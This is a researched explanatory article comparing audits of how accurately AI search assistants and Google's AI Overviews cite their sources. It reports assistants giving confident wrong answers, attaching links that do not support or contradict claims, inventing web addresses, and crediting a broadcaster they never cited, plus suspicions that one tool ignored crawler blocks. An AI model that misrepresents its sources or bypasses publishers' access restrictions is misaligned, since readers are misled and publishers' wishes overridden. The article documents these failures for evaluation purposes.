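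If an experimenter plants a code on only one web page and the code appears in an assistant's answer, it must have come from that page. Ordinary facts can't be traced this way because they appear in many places. Even if logs confirm that an assistant fetched a university's lawn guide, they can't show that its advice on mowing came from the guide.

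## Audits of answers about the news

Journalism researchers and news organisations have also tested how well assistants handle sources, since publishers worry that assistants misreport their work and draw away their readers. In the earliest of three large audits run between February 2025 and February 2026, more than 60% of answers were wrong. In the next, 45% had a serious problem, and in the latest, the best systems got over 90% right. The audits set different tasks and counted different things as failures, so these figures are not reliable evidence of rapid progress.

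### Finding an article from an excerpt

In February 2025 the Tow Center for Digital Journalism at Columbia University tested whether eight assistants could identify a news article from an excerpt (*AI Search Has a Citation Problem*, Columbia Journalism Review). The researchers picked ten articles at random from each of 20 publishers and chose an excerpt from each article by hand. They used only excerpts for which an ordinary Google search returned the original article among its first three results. They gave every excerpt to every assistant and asked for the article's headline, publisher, date and web address, making 200 queries per assistant and 1,600 in all.

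The researchers then checked by hand whether each answer had the right article, publisher and web address. More than 60% of the answers were wrong, and the tools failed in different ways.

| Tool | Result over 200 queries |
|---|---|
| Perplexity | 37% of answers wrong |
| ChatGPT Search | 134 articles wrongly identified, no refusals |
| DeepSeek Search | 115 excerpts credited to the wrong source |
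| Grok 3 | 94% of answers wrong, 154 citations leading to error pages |
| Gemini | one completely correct answer |
| Copilot | more refusals than answers |

The researchers expected the tools to indicate when they couldn't identify an article, though not to identify every one. Apart from Copilot, the tools mostly gave a wrong answer instead. Only 15 of ChatGPT's 200 answers expressed any doubt.

The paid tools, Perplexity Pro and Grok 3, gave more right answers and more wrong answers than their free counterparts, which was possible because they declined less often. Suppose a free tool gets 40 of 100 queries right, gets 30 wrong and declines the rest, while the paid version gets 45 right and 45 wrong. The paid version finds more articles, but any answer it gives is less likely to be right.

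More than half of the answers from Gemini and Grok 3 had invented or broken addresses, which also appear in long research reports. Grok 3 often named the right article but gave an address that didn't exist, so its 94% error rate probably includes many answers in which only the link was wrong. Grok 2 tended to link to a publisher's homepage, so the link worked but the reader still had to find the article.

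This test is weak evidence of whether citations support ordinary claims, because the researchers supplied an excerpt and asked the tool to find the page it came from. An assistant could fail to find the newspaper that printed a sentence about weeds, but still find a good lawn guide and report it correctly. The tools may also have been at a disadvantage, since Google can match an excerpt word for word, while an assistant that rewrites its queries, as ChatGPT does, may lose the exact wording. That would explain why a search failed, but not why the assistant confidently gave a wrong answer.

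CJR acknowledges that the task may not reflect how people use these tools. The researchers also ran each excerpt only once per tool and expect that a repeat would produce different answers. An average over 1,600 queries can be reliable despite that variation, but the result for any one article or publisher is much less certain.

### Copies, blocked crawlers and licensing deals

Some links in the Tow Center test led to copies of articles, including syndicated copies, which other sites such as Yahoo News republish by arrangement with the original publisher. Perplexity has a partnership with the Texas Tribune, yet Perplexity Pro cited syndicated copies for three of the Tribune's ten excerpts, and the free version cited an unofficial copy for one. ChatGPT cited a Yahoo copy of a *USA Today* article, although *USA Today* blocks ChatGPT's crawler, the program that collects pages.

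A faithful copy serves a reader who only wants to check a claim almost as well as the original, because it supports the same sentences. But the original publisher loses the visit and often the credit. If that publisher has opted out, its work still appears under another site's name. Readers can also be misled if the publisher corrects the original and nobody corrects the copy.

Publishers use a file called robots.txt to ask crawlers not to visit certain pages, but the file has no legal force. Perplexity Pro correctly identified nearly a third of 90 excerpts from articles that it should not have been able to access. Perplexity's free version identified all ten excerpts from *National Geographic*, which blocks Perplexity's crawlers and charges for the articles. CJR suspects that Perplexity ignored the block but notes that it could have found the information in other publications. Checking whether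 Perplexity requested the pages would require *National Geographic*'s server logs.

Licensing deals often give an AI company direct access to a publisher's articles, but they don't guarantee correct citations. *Time* has deals with OpenAI and Perplexity and was among the publishers whose articles the tools identified most accurately. ChatGPT identified only one of ten excerpts from the *San Francisco Chronicle*, whose owner, Hearst, has a deal with OpenAI, and it gave no link for that one. One success in ten is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from under 1% to about 45%, and the test is too small to show whether deals help on average. *Time*'s chief operating officer, Mark Howard, said that the companies intended to show partners' content accurately but had not committed to being right every time.

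CJR asked all the companies for comment, but only OpenAI and Microsoft replied. OpenAI said it had worked with partners to improve the accuracy of in-line citations and that publishers could manage how they appear in its search. Microsoft said it respects robots.txt. Neither company addressed the specific findings, and OpenAI's statement was nearly identical to the one it had sent about an earlier Tow Center test in 2024.

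### Journalists grading whole answers

The European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters, and the BBC ran a study much closer to ordinary use, *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025). In May and June 2025, 22 broadcasters in 18 countries put the same 30 questions to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. The questions came from real audience searches, such as "Who is the Pope?" and "How did Trump calculate the tariffs?" Journalists graded 2,709 answers in 14 languages without seeing which assistant had written them.

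The reviewers graded each answer on accuracy, sourcing, context, the separation of opinion from fact, and whether the assistant had added opinions that a reader might attribute to the broadcaster. They rated each aspect as having no issues, some issues or significant issues. An issue was significant if it had a material effect on that aspect of the answer. For example, an error of accuracy was significant if it could materially mislead the reader. Overall, 45% of answers had at least one significant issue, and 81% had an issue of some size.

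The table gives the share of answers with significant problems. The last three rows are calculated from the counts that the EBU published.

| | ChatGPT | Copilot | Gemini | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any significant problem | 36% | 37% | 76% | 30% |
| Sourcing | 24% | 15% | 72% | 15% |
| General accuracy | 20% | 18% | 14% | 16% |
| Direct quotations, where the answer had any | 11% | 4% | 20% | 11% |
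| Context | 10% | 23% | 13% | 10% |

Gemini had by far the worst sourcing but the fewest answers with serious factual errors outside quotations, so the assistant that gets the most facts right can also be the hardest to check.

### What the 31% for sourcing includes

Across all four assistants, 31% of answers had a significant sourcing problem. Gemini gave 483 of those 848 answers, and the share for the other three assistants was 18%. The 31% includes answers with no link to a specific page, which made up 42% of Gemini's answers. Roughly another 30% of Gemini's answers had at least one link but still had a significant sourcing problem.

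The journalists graded whole answers, so the 31% is a share of answers, not the share of citations that fail to support their claims. An answer with many citations has more chances to fail. If each citation had a 5% chance of a serious fault, and one fault were enough to fail the answer, an answer with ten citations would fail about 40% of the time.

Gemini also often named a broadcaster as its source but linked to another site or gave no link. Evaluators found this in 54% of its answers and in no more than 4% of any other assistant's. When CBC, the Canadian broadcaster, asked how the Los Angeles fires had started, Gemini gave the causes "according to CBC News" and listed five sources, none of them from CBC.

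The study's prompt may have encouraged this. Every question began with an instruction to use the broadcaster's sources where possible, and the EBU suggests that Gemini may have claimed to follow it without doing so. The grades may therefore exaggerate how often Gemini would do this when asked a question without that instruction. The prompt is less likely to explain the missing links, since the other assistants received the same instruction and usually supplied them.

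### Sources that didn't contain the claim

In the plainest failures, the cited page did not contain the claim. ChatGPT gave the Swiss broadcaster SRF a detailed answer about China's exports and cited two sources, but neither source contained many of the figures in the answer. Perplexity wrote that the German news programme *Tagesschau* describes Viktor Orbán's rule in Hungary as authoritarian and illiberal, but the *Tagesschau* page it cited doesn't contain that description. In one of SRF's tests, ChatGPT wrote that the European Union had repeatedly raised concerns about the rule of law in Hungary, but the SRF article it cited reported that the EU was reluctant to criticise Hungary.

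Other links had almost nothing to do with the subject. Weeks after the death of Pope Francis, ChatGPT told the Finnish broadcaster Yle that he was still pope, and one of its two links led to Wikipedia's article about Yle. Perplexity gave the Belgian broadcaster VRT nine links for a question about the renaming of the Gulf of Mexico but referred to only three of them in its answer. The other six included a 2012 article about a mumps outbreak. Yle's journalists called such links "ceremonial citations".

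Some claims matched their source but were still misleading. Copilot told the BBC that a bird flu vaccine trial "is underway in Oxford", citing a BBC article from 2006. ChatGPT told VRT that climate change had intensified 25 of the 219 extreme weather events analysed in 2024. Its source reported 219 events but had studied only 29 in detail, and climate change had intensified 25 of those. A reader of the answer would conclude that climate change had intensified about 11% of the events analysed, when the correct figure was 86%. An auditor who checked only that the number 25 appeared in the source would have missed the error.

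ChatGPT, Copilot and Gemini also produced links to pages that never existed, including some on the broadcasters' own sites. The Norwegian broadcaster NRK worried that readers who followed such a link on a divisive subject would think NRK had quietly removed an article. Readers are unlikely to identify these problems themselves, since journalists reported that checking one answer could take several hours.

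### How far to trust the journalists' grades

The journalists who graded the answers work for news organisations that compete with AI assistants for audiences, and one of those organisations, CBC/Radio-Canada, is suing OpenAI. The report also calls for regulators to act. The journalists did not see the assistants' names, which protects against favouring one company over another but not against a general suspicion of AI answers. The report prints many examples, so readers can judge for themselves whether the grade "significant" was fair.

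Grades also varied between broadcasters. The share of answers with any significant problem ranged from 26% to 67%, and the share with sourcing problems from 14% to 51%. The EBU attributes this partly to possible differences between graders, and partly to language and how easily assistants can find each broadcaster's pages. Each answer seems to have had only one grader, a journalist. Project teams then checked every problem marked as significant. This would catch false alarms but not problems the journalist had missed, so it probably lowered the total.

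Many of the broadcasters normally block AI crawlers but lifted the blocks for the test, so the same assistants might give users worse sourcing when the blocks are in place. The EBU report includes no replies from the developers.

The BBC had run a similar test on its own in December 2024, so its results from the two rounds can be roughly compared. The share of answers with a significant problem fell from 51% of 362 to 37% of 237, a larger drop than chance alone would explain. The share with serious sourcing problems fell to between 10% and 15% for ChatGPT, Copilot and Perplexity, but stayed at about 47% for Gemini. The BBC had used paid versions of ChatGPT, Copilot and Perplexity in the first round and free ones in the second, which should have made improvement harder. But the organisers fixed the second set of questions further in advance, so fewer of them concerned fast-moving stories,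 which assistants handle badly. The assistants probably did improve, but this comparison can't show by how much.

### Questions about the same day's news

The most recent of the three audits has the best results. Suzgun, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries*, tested six models over two weeks in February 2026. Each day they collected articles from six BBC services, in English, French, Arabic, Hindi, Russian and Turkish. Gemini 3 Flash turned these into five-option multiple-choice questions, each about a specific detail such as a figure or the location of planned talks. All six models answered the same 2,100 questions with web search on and instructions to cite their sources. The BBC figures for the two Gemini models come from Stanford HAI's *Reading Today's Headlines Through AI* (2026), a summary by two of the researchers.

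| Model | Correct answers | Answers with at least one link | Answers citing the BBC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 95.6% | 98.3% | 6.9% |
| Grok 4 | 95.0% | 88.1% | 28.5% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 93.7% | 84.7% | 4.1% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 90.4% | 96.2% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5 | 85.0% | 97.8% | 0.2% |
| GPT-4o mini | 69.0% | 86.2% | 0.0% |

Multiple choice inflates the models' scores. When the researchers asked the same questions with and without the options on a single day in April 2026, accuracy fell from 87% with them to about 70% without them, though the models' ranking stayed the same. Gemini 3 Flash narrowly beat Grok 4, but this is weak evidence that it is more accurate, because it also wrote the questions.

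Suzgun and colleagues counted links and the sites they led to, but they didn't measure whether the linked pages supported the answers, so the audit has no figure for citation precision. GPT-5 attached a link to nearly every answer and ranked fifth for accuracy, while Gemini 3 Pro cited least often and ranked third. A right answer with a link may not have come from the linked page, because the models still got 51% to 61% of the questions about the United States and Canada right with web search switched off. Guessing would get 20%.

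Three language models sorted the 1,497 wrong answers by cause. In 39% of cases the answering model had found nothing sufficiently relevant, and in 33% it had found a related source with different details. It had misread the right source in only 3%. The exact shares are uncertain, because all three models agreed on just over half of the errors and developers' interfaces show only part of what a model retrieves. The pattern is still believable, because the examples are easy to follow. In one, the correct answer came from a BBC Hindi article, which reported that Indians make up 7% of the world's merchant mariners. One model answered 10% after finding an English-language shipping site that gave 10–12%. The answer was marked wrong, although a link to the shipping site would have supported it.

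Every model was least accurate in Hindi, where average accuracy was 79%, compared with 89–91% in the other languages. The researchers link this to a reliance on English sources, because models cited English Wikipedia more than any other site for Hindi questions. But it received only 3.1% of those citations, which is weak evidence for the cause of a ten-point gap. The wrong answers that match English sources are stronger evidence. All the requests also came from servers in the United States, which may have steered the searches towards English pages. In addition, BBC Hindi carries more local stories, on which models are less accurate in any language.

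The models did much worse when a question contained a mistake. Over four days, the researchers changed one detail in each of 100 English questions and added an option for insufficient information. One question asked about the six survivors of an avalanche, but one of its options correctly described the nine victims. A source could contain every word of that option and still be about the wrong people. Accuracy had been between 88% and 96%, but fell to 70% for Grok 4, 55% for Gemini 3 Pro, 46% for Claude 4.5 Sonnet and 19% for GPT-5. Real users' mistakes may be easier or harder to spot than these, so the drop shows a risk but doesn't measure how often it leads to errors in ordinary use.

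The rates in the BBC column may partly reflect crawlers' access to the site. The BBC restricts AI crawlers and has threatened legal action against Perplexity, so a company that respects its wishes will cite it less, however good its search is. Grok 4's higher rate may reflect looser crawling, since Chen and colleagues found that xAI's fetcher presents itself as an ordinary browser. The Gemini rates may be too low, because Gemini returned redirect addresses that the researchers' software couldn't trace to a site. Most correct answers relied on pages other than the BBC article behind the question, or perhaps on no page at all. Suzgun and colleagues describe the systems as the ones the public uses, but they sent their questions through developer interfaces, and the consumer apps may search differently.

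### Comparing the headline figures

The three audits would score the same behaviour differently. The table shows how their rules apply to four kinds of answer. Some entries are judgments about how a grader would probably decide.

| Answer | Excerpt test | Journalists' grades | Same-day questions | Does the cited page support it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right, with a link to a syndicated copy | wrong address | probably no problem | correct | yes |
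| Right, with no link | incomplete | significant sourcing problem | correct | no page to check |
| A figure from a related article, with a link to it | wrong article | depends on the grader | wrong | yes |
| A refusal | recorded separately | left out | probably wrong | no claim to check |

The difference between two audits' headline figures is therefore meaningless. Gemini, for example, gave only one completely correct answer in the Tow Center test and had the most problems in the broadcasters' study, then came top in the February 2026 audit. Its models surely improved over that year, but much of its rise comes from the change of task. The broadcasters marked Gemini down mainly for its sourcing, which the 2026 audit didn't score, and it was already ahead of the other three assistants on general accuracy in their study.

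Only the two BBC rounds come close to repeating the same test. When the study came out, the EBU (2025) said it was looking for ways to continue the research on a rolling basis, which would be expensive as long as hundreds of journalists have to read the answers. In July 2026, Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026), a report on an EBU event in Geneva, still cited 45% and 31%. The answers behind those figures were by then more than a year old. OpenAI had replaced the model that wrote ChatGPT's answers before the study was published.

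## Claim-by-claim audits of general and medical answers

Some auditors check every claim in an answer, whereas the broadcasters' journalists graded whole answers. These auditors split an answer into claims, open the page cited for each one and decide whether the page supports it. In published results, the share of unsupported claims ranges from about a tenth to well over half, partly because assistants differ and partly because auditors follow different rules.

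### How the rules change the score

Here is an invented answer to a question about removing a tick, with one link per sentence:

- Grip the tick close to the skin with tweezers and pull it straight up. (page A)
- Wash the bite with soap and water, and see a doctor if a rash or fever follows. (page B)
- Most tick bites don't lead to Lyme disease. (page C)

Page A supports its whole sentence. Page B covers washing the bite but not when to see a doctor. Page C, a paywalled journal article, supports its sentence, but only a subscriber can confirm that.

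| How the auditor counts | Leaves page C out | Counts page C as a failure | Pays to read page C |
|---|---|---|---|
| By sentence; partial support fails | 1 of 2 (50%) | 1 of 3 (33%) | 2 of 3 (67%) |
| By sentence; partial support passes | 2 of 2 (100%) | 2 of 3 (67%) | 3 of 3 (100%) |
| By separate claim | 3 of 4 (75%) | 3 of 5 (60%) | 4 of 5 (80%) |

The same answer scores from 33% to 100%. The bottom row splits each of the first two sentences in two, so page B counts as support for the washing advice and only the advice about a doctor fails. That row's score still depends on how finely the auditor splits the sentences. If "with tweezers" is counted as a separate claim, the score rises from 3 of 4 (75%) to 4 of 5 (80%).

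Auditors also have to decide which pages can count as support for a claim. If page A mentions rashes and fever, an auditor who accepts support from any page cited in the answer will pass the advice about a doctor, but one who checks only the attached link will fail it. A reader who clicks that link won't find the advice.

### Human readers and medical questions

Liu and colleagues used the strictest of these counting rules in their 2023 audit, except when several pages together supported a whole sentence. Their 34 paid readers took about four minutes for each answer with citations. Three readers independently marked each of 250 answers, and pairs of them agreed at least 82% of the time. The four services differed greatly.

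| Service | Citation recall | Citation precision | Readers' rating of usefulness, out of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| perplexity.ai | 68.7% | 72.7% | 4.56 |
| NeevaAI | 67.6% | 72.0% | 4.48 |
| Bing Chat | 58.7% | 89.5% | 4.34 |
| YouChat | 11.1% | 63.6% | 4.62 |

Average recall was 51.5% across the four services, but 65% without YouChat, which often gave no citations. Recall also varied by type of question. It was 63% for past Google queries that have a short answer in Wikipedia, and 44% for essay questions from the entrance exam of All Souls College, Oxford. Liu and colleagues suspect that when a search finds nothing that answers the question directly, the system writes an answer anyway and leaves more of it unsupported.

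Checking tens of thousands of links by hand is too slow, so in *An Automated Framework for Assessing How Well LLMs Cite Relevant Medical References*, Wu, Wu and colleagues (2025) had a language model do most of the reading. Their software, SourceCheckup, checked about 58,000 pairs of statements and sources from seven models' answers to 800 medical questions. Depending on the model, 50% to 90% of answers contained something that their sources didn't fully support. For GPT-4o with web search, about 30% of statements had no support, and nearly half of the answers included at least one such statement.

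Stanford HAI's *Generating Medical Errors* (2024), by members of the same team, covers an earlier round of testing with five models and gives more detail on the effect of web search. Four of the models invented many of their web addresses. The fifth, a version of GPT-4 that searched the web first, did not, but up to 30% of its statements were unsupported by any page it cited. Just over half of its answers were fully supported, compared with about 10% for Gemini Pro, the lowest-scoring model. GPT-4o's results in the later article are almost the same as GPT-4's in this one, though the questions had changed.

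These results are poor even under a lenient rule that passed a statement if any source in the same answer supported it. The failures also seem to cluster in certain answers. If each claim had an independent 30% chance of failing, only 17% of five-claim answers would be fully supported, not the half observed. The type of question is probably one reason. GPT-4 with search did best on questions based on the Mayo Clinic's patient pages and on UpToDate, a reference work for doctors. On questions from a Reddit forum where the public asks doctors for advice, its sources fully supported only 30% of its answers. Those questions are probably the closest to what patients type into a chatbot.

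Some errors could matter to a patient. One GPT-4 answer cited a paper for the claim that the diagnostic criteria for gambling addiction apply equally to all groups, but the paper's conclusion was the opposite.

### The right page under the wrong link

An assistant may find a page that supports a sentence but link the sentence to a different page. Narayanan Venkit, Zhou and colleagues (2025) designed the *DeepTRACE* audit to detect this. In August 2025 they put 303 questions to nine public search and research tools. Experts in various fields supplied 135 of the questions, and the other 168 were debate questions with a built-in slant, such as why alternative energy can't replace fossil fuels. A judge model compared every statement with every source the answer listed, whether or not the answer linked the two.

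They calculated eight measures. Three describe the text: whether it is one-sided, whether it is both one-sided and overconfident, and how much of it is relevant. Three describe the source list: how many sources the answer never cites, how many relevant statements none of the sources support, and how many sources are needed to support the answer. The last two are citation accuracy, which is close to citation precision, and citation thoroughness, which measures how often the answer links a statement to a listed source when that source supports it.

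In the paper's example, an answer has seven statements, five sources and seven citations. Four citations lead to a page that supports the statement, so accuracy is 4/7, or 57%. Of the other three, two are attached to a statement that no listed source supports, and one to a statement that a different listed source supports. There are ten pairs of a statement and a source that supports it, and the answer cites four of them, so thoroughness is 4/10, or 40%.

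Narayanan Venkit and colleagues report citation accuracy of between 40% and 68% for the search modes of Bing Copilot, Perplexity and You.com, and between 50% and 79% for agents that write long reports. They also report that the search tools often cited an irrelevant page when a supporting one was in their list of sources. The paper's stated range across all systems is 40–80%, but its results include a score of 31% for GPT-5 with web search.

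According to the paper, 97.5% of the relevant statements from Perplexity's research mode had no support from any source, yet 58% of its citations were accurate. Its average report had about six citations, so three or four should have led to a supporting page, but hardly any of its roughly seven relevant statements had support. The accurate citations would have to belong almost entirely to statements that the judge had classed as irrelevant. That is possible but odd, so the 97.5% figure shouldn't carry much weight without an explanation.

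Vykopal, Pikuliak and colleagues got much better results in the second half of 2025 (*Assessing Web Search Credibility and Response Groundedness in Chat Assistants*, 2026). They took 100 claims that fact-checkers had debunked, 20 each on health, climate change, the war in Ukraine, US politics and local matters. They phrased each claim in six ways, three as a user who wants to check it and three as a user who believes it, and entered every version on the assistants' own websites. "Groundedness" is the share of factual claims in the answers that at least one cited page supports.

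| | GPT-4o | GPT-5 | Perplexity | Qwen Chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Groundedness | 83% | 85% | 86% | 74% |
| Credible sources, among those with a rating | 75% | 71% | 86% | 80% |
| Non-credible sources, among those with a rating | 2.3% | 2.0% | 0.7% | 1.1% |
| Conversations that cite a disinformation site | 14% | 15% | 3.5% | 4% |

GPT-5's 31% and 85% are not directly comparable, because Vykopal and colleagues checked any text without its own link against every page cited in the conversation, which makes it easier to pass. Their subject was also unusually well documented, since every claim had at least one fact-check on the web. About a quarter of the two OpenAI models' citations, and a third of Perplexity's, went to fact-checking sites. A question about a local bus service or a rare drug interaction may have no page that addresses it so directly.

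### How a correct answer can lack support

Google's AI Overviews reach far more people than any of these chatbots. At the request of The New York Times, the AI company Oumi tested them on SimpleQA, a set of more than 4,000 difficult factual questions from OpenAI. *Oumi's Study Finds 50% of AI Overviews Untrustworthy* (Webb, 2026) explains that GPT-5 compared each overview with the known answer, and Oumi's own model, HallOumi++, checked every claim against the cited sources. Of the 1,609 overviews Oumi could process in full in early 2026, 91% gave the right answer, but only 39% were both right and fully supported. Another 52% were right but had at least one unsupported claim.

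These results are consistent because the two checks cover different things. An overview is correct if it answers the question, but it is fully supported only if the cited pages back everything in it. For example, an overview might cite a good source for the year a museum opened, then add a detail about the building that no cited page mentions. Oumi would count it as correct but not fully supported. So the 52% doesn't mean that half of all overviews had no source for the answer itself.

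The main answer can lack support too, since it may come from the model's training or from a page that the model didn't cite. In a case that Stanford HAI describes, GPT-4 recommended a starting dose of 360 joules for one type of defibrillator and cited a source that covered only the other type. Even if the dose is right, a doctor can't confirm it from that page.

Support from a linked source doesn't make an answer correct, either. The Times article, which the Miami Herald reprinted as *How accurate are Google's AI overviews?*, describes an overview that said the Bob Marley Museum opened in 1987, but the museum opened in 1986. One of the overview's three links led to a Wikipedia page that gave both years, so a judge could have found support for the wrong year. In Oumi's data, about half of the claims in incorrect overviews were supported. Another overview said there was no record of the cellist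 Yo-Yo Ma's induction into the Classical Music Hall of Fame, even though it linked to the hall's own list of members, which includes him.

Amani and colleagues scored the accuracy of claims in donated chat histories and found that claims with no support in any cited or retrieved page were less accurate than the rest. For ChatGPT, claims supported by the nearest link averaged 3.47, while claims supported only by search results it hadn't cited averaged 3.33. Having evidence somewhere seems to matter more for accuracy than having the link in the right place, although readers need the link.

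### Why two audits of AI Overviews disagree

A third of the claims in Oumi's sample had no support. *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery, 2026) found a lower share of unsupported claims, 11.0%. The researchers entered 55,393 trending searches between 13 March and 21 April 2026, got an overview for 13.7% of them, and checked 98,020 claims. The cited pages contradicted or conflicted with 4.1% of the claims. For another 7.0%, the researchers found nothing relevant in the page text that their software could retrieve.

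Much of the difference probably comes from what the judge could read. Many links in AI Overviews open a page at a particular passage. Oumi used only overviews in which every link did this, and it treated those passages, along with page titles and addresses, as the evidence, so a claim supported only by the next paragraph would fail. Xu and colleagues collected the full content of the cited pages. The questions also differed. SimpleQA questions cover obscure facts and were chosen to be difficult, while trending searches concern subjects that many sites are writing about at the time.

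The two percentages also have different implications for whole answers, because the overviews contained different numbers of claims. Xu and colleagues' totals average about 13 claims per overview. If each claim had an independent 11% chance of being unsupported, 78% of overviews would contain at least one unsupported claim. Unsupported claims probably cluster in certain overviews, which would lower that share. Oumi's overviews averaged about three claims, so each had fewer chances of containing an unsupported one.

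The Times also reported that overviews became more accurate but less well supported when Google moved from Gemini 2 to Gemini 3. It said the share of correct answers without full support rose from 37% to 56%. But in Webb's comparison of 158 questions for which Oumi had usable overviews from both periods, the same two numbers are shares of all answers. Among correct answers, the figures would be about 42% and 60%. The increase is too large to be chance alone, but 158 questions selected for having usable links are weak evidence about Google Search as a whole.

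Google told the Times that the study had "serious holes", objecting that SimpleQA contains errors and doesn't resemble what people search for. The second objection is a good one, and the lower rate for trending searches partly supports it. Errors in the answer key matter less here, because checking whether sources support an answer doesn't involve the key. Oumi, for its part, sells tools for building models like the one it used as a judge.

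### Ten models on the same questions

*Verified Misguidance* (Seo, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) is the largest comparison of current assistants. It used 11,200 questions from 28 Stack Exchange communities, where people ask one another about subjects such as medicine, law, programming and personal finance. The researchers sent every question to ten models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI and Perplexity within 15 days, without telling the models how to cite. They could evaluate 761,495 pairs, each consisting of a sentence from an answer and its source.

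A judge model scored each pair from 1 to 5 for how faithfully the sentence reflected the page. It gave 30.6% of citations a 1 or 2. The rate ranged from 12.3% for Anthropic's Haiku model to 44.9% for the worst model, and GPT-5's was 42.3%. Few scores fell in the middle, since most sentences either matched the page well or contained something that wasn't on it at all. Rules for partial support would therefore change these results less than they change the tick answer's score.

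Models from the same company had similar results. Seo and colleagues attribute 88% to 96% of the variation in citation quality to the company, and infer that search systems matter more than models. But companies also train their models differently and attach links in different ways, so the company's influence may not come from search. For instance, if a company's models put one link at the end of a paragraph, a check of only the last sentence could fail a link that supports the earlier ones.

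### How far to trust an automated judge

All these results, except those from the 2023 audit, depend on language models to judge whether a source supports a claim. Researchers usually compare a model's judgments with human judgments on a small sample.

| Audit | Judge | Sample that people checked | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford HAI's account of SourceCheckup | GPT-4 | hundreds of statements and sources | agreed with the doctors' consensus more often than doctors agreed with one another |
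| Narayanan Venkit and colleagues | GPT-5 | 100 pairs | correlation of 0.62 |
| Seo and colleagues | GPT-4o mini | 200 items for each type of judgement | kappa of 0.79–0.88 |
| Webb | HallOumi++ | 25 correct overviews | no false positives, about 3% false negatives |
| Vykopal and colleagues | Llama 3.3 70B | none of their own | relied on earlier tests of a similar model |

Kappa measures agreement beyond chance, with 1 as perfect agreement, so Seo and colleagues' judge did well. A correlation of 0.62 is more modest. If people and the judge each approved half of the pairs, that correlation would mean they agreed on 81% of them. Oumi's error rates are low, but 25 overviews contain only about 75 claims, too few to rule out a much higher rate.

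The effect of these errors depends on how many claims are really unsupported. Let s be the true share, d the chance that the judge catches an unsupported claim, and f the chance that it wrongly rejects a supported one. The audit will then report

s × d + (1 − s) × f

Suppose the judge catches 90% of unsupported claims and wrongly rejects 10% of supported ones. If 10% of claims are unsupported, the audit will report 18%. If 30% are, it will report 34%, and if half are, it will report 50% because the errors cancel out. Such a judge makes good assistants look worse than they are and narrows the gap between good and bad ones. With a better judge, which wrongly rejects only 5% of supported claims, a reported 11% would mean a true rate of about 7%, and a reported 42% would mean about 44%. The low figure for AI Overviews is therefore more sensitive to the judge's mistakes than the high figure for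 GPT-5. A larger sample wouldn't fix this, because the judge would keep making the same kinds of mistakes.

*GANDR* (2026), which presents a tool for checking legal answers, measures such mistakes. Two people with legal training labelled 148 claims without seeing the tool's verdicts. They questioned 80% of the claims that the tool had flagged as needing attention, and the tool had flagged 87.5% of all the claims they questioned. It would probably catch a smaller share in ordinary use, because three quarters of the sample were claims it had flagged, which left few approved claims in which a missed error could turn up.

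The tool was better at flagging a problem than at identifying its type, such as partial support or a wrong citation. It also had trouble with claims that something doesn't exist, for which there may be no page to cite. The annotators worked from the tool's list of claims, so they couldn't notice any it had dropped when splitting the answer, and the percentages don't include those claims.

Other errors arise before the judge gives a verdict. Vykopal and colleagues had to create a separate category for sentences such as "posts online claim that the vaccine is dangerous". Without it, their software would often treat the rumour as the assistant's own claim and mark it as contradicted. Their judge also received only the five 500-character passages that best matched each claim, so it could miss support elsewhere on the page.

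Missing pages may be a bigger problem than wrong verdicts. Narayanan Venkit and colleagues couldn't open about 15% of the cited pages and left them out. Seo and colleagues retrieved the pages for only 63% of their citations, and the missing pages were mostly from forums and question-and-answer sites that block automated visitors. They call their failure rates lower bounds because these sites are the most likely to be problematic. That reasoning makes sense for source quality, but it is only a guess for faithfulness, since an assistant can report a forum post accurately.

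### Poor sources that do support the claim

An accurate summary of a bad page passes a support audit, so Seo and colleagues also rated whether each type of source suited the subject. A personal blog might be acceptable for a cooking question but not for a medical one. By this standard 27.1% of citations were unsuitable, and the rate nearly doubled for subjects such as health and money. Choosing unsuitable sources and misreporting sources were largely unrelated problems. GPT-5 chose unsuitable sources only 8.0% of the time but often misreported its sources. Haiku misreported few of its sources, but 30.1% were unsuitable. Xu and colleagues likewise found little connection between the quality of a source and how accurately AI Overviews reported it, so a company that chooses better websites may not get more accurate citations.

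Disinformation was rare in the conversations that Vykopal and colleagues collected, but it was concentrated in certain subjects. The four assistants cited about 130 disinformation sources on the war in Ukraine, roughly three quarters of which had ties to Russian propaganda outlets. The user's attitude made a small difference. GPT-4o's share of non-credible sources was 1.8% when the user wanted to check a claim and 2.7% when the user believed it. Qwen Chat seldom cited a non-credible source, but when it did, such sources supported around 60% of the factual claims in the answer. All these figures exclude websites without a credibility rating.

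Some cited pages were written by language models. *Synthetic Sources?*, a 2026 audit by Allaham and Diakopoulos, collected the sources that ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity cited for 712 questions about politics, health and the environment. The researchers used Pangram, a program that detects AI-written text, to check the 19,154 pages they could read. It classed about 16% as AI-generated. The rate was 28% for Copilot, 15% for Gemini, 9% for Perplexity and 7% for ChatGPT. Nearly all of the pages it flagged were on websites outside the 25 most cited.

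The true share of AI-written pages may be higher, because Pangram missed 31% of 105 articles from news and lifestyle sites that journalists had identified as AI-generated. If it missed the same proportion of the cited pages, the real figure would be about 23%. However, nobody has confirmed that all 105 articles were AI-written, and Pangram made no mistakes on 200 texts by people and 200 that the researchers had generated for the test. The researchers also had no way to check the pages Pangram flagged. None of the 200 flagged pages they looked at disclosed the use of AI.

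An AI-written page can still be accurate. Some of the flagged pages are on PubMed Central, the US government's archive of medical papers, where an author may have used a model to polish the English. The worry is pages that nobody checked. If a model invents a figure, a website publishes it and an assistant then cites the website, auditors will count the claim as supported.

### Why users may encourage bad citations

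Companies can use people's preferences to train assistants, so it matters whether people notice bad citations. Miroyan, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Search Arena*, gathered 12,652 votes from a public website where users compared two anonymous search assistants' answers to their own question. The researchers then estimated how features of an answer relate to its chance of winning. They used the Bradley-Terry model, in which the probability that answer A beats answer B is

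1 / (1 + e^(−βx))

where x is the difference between the answers on some feature, on a normalised scale, and β is how strongly that feature goes with winning. A β of zero means that the feature makes no difference.

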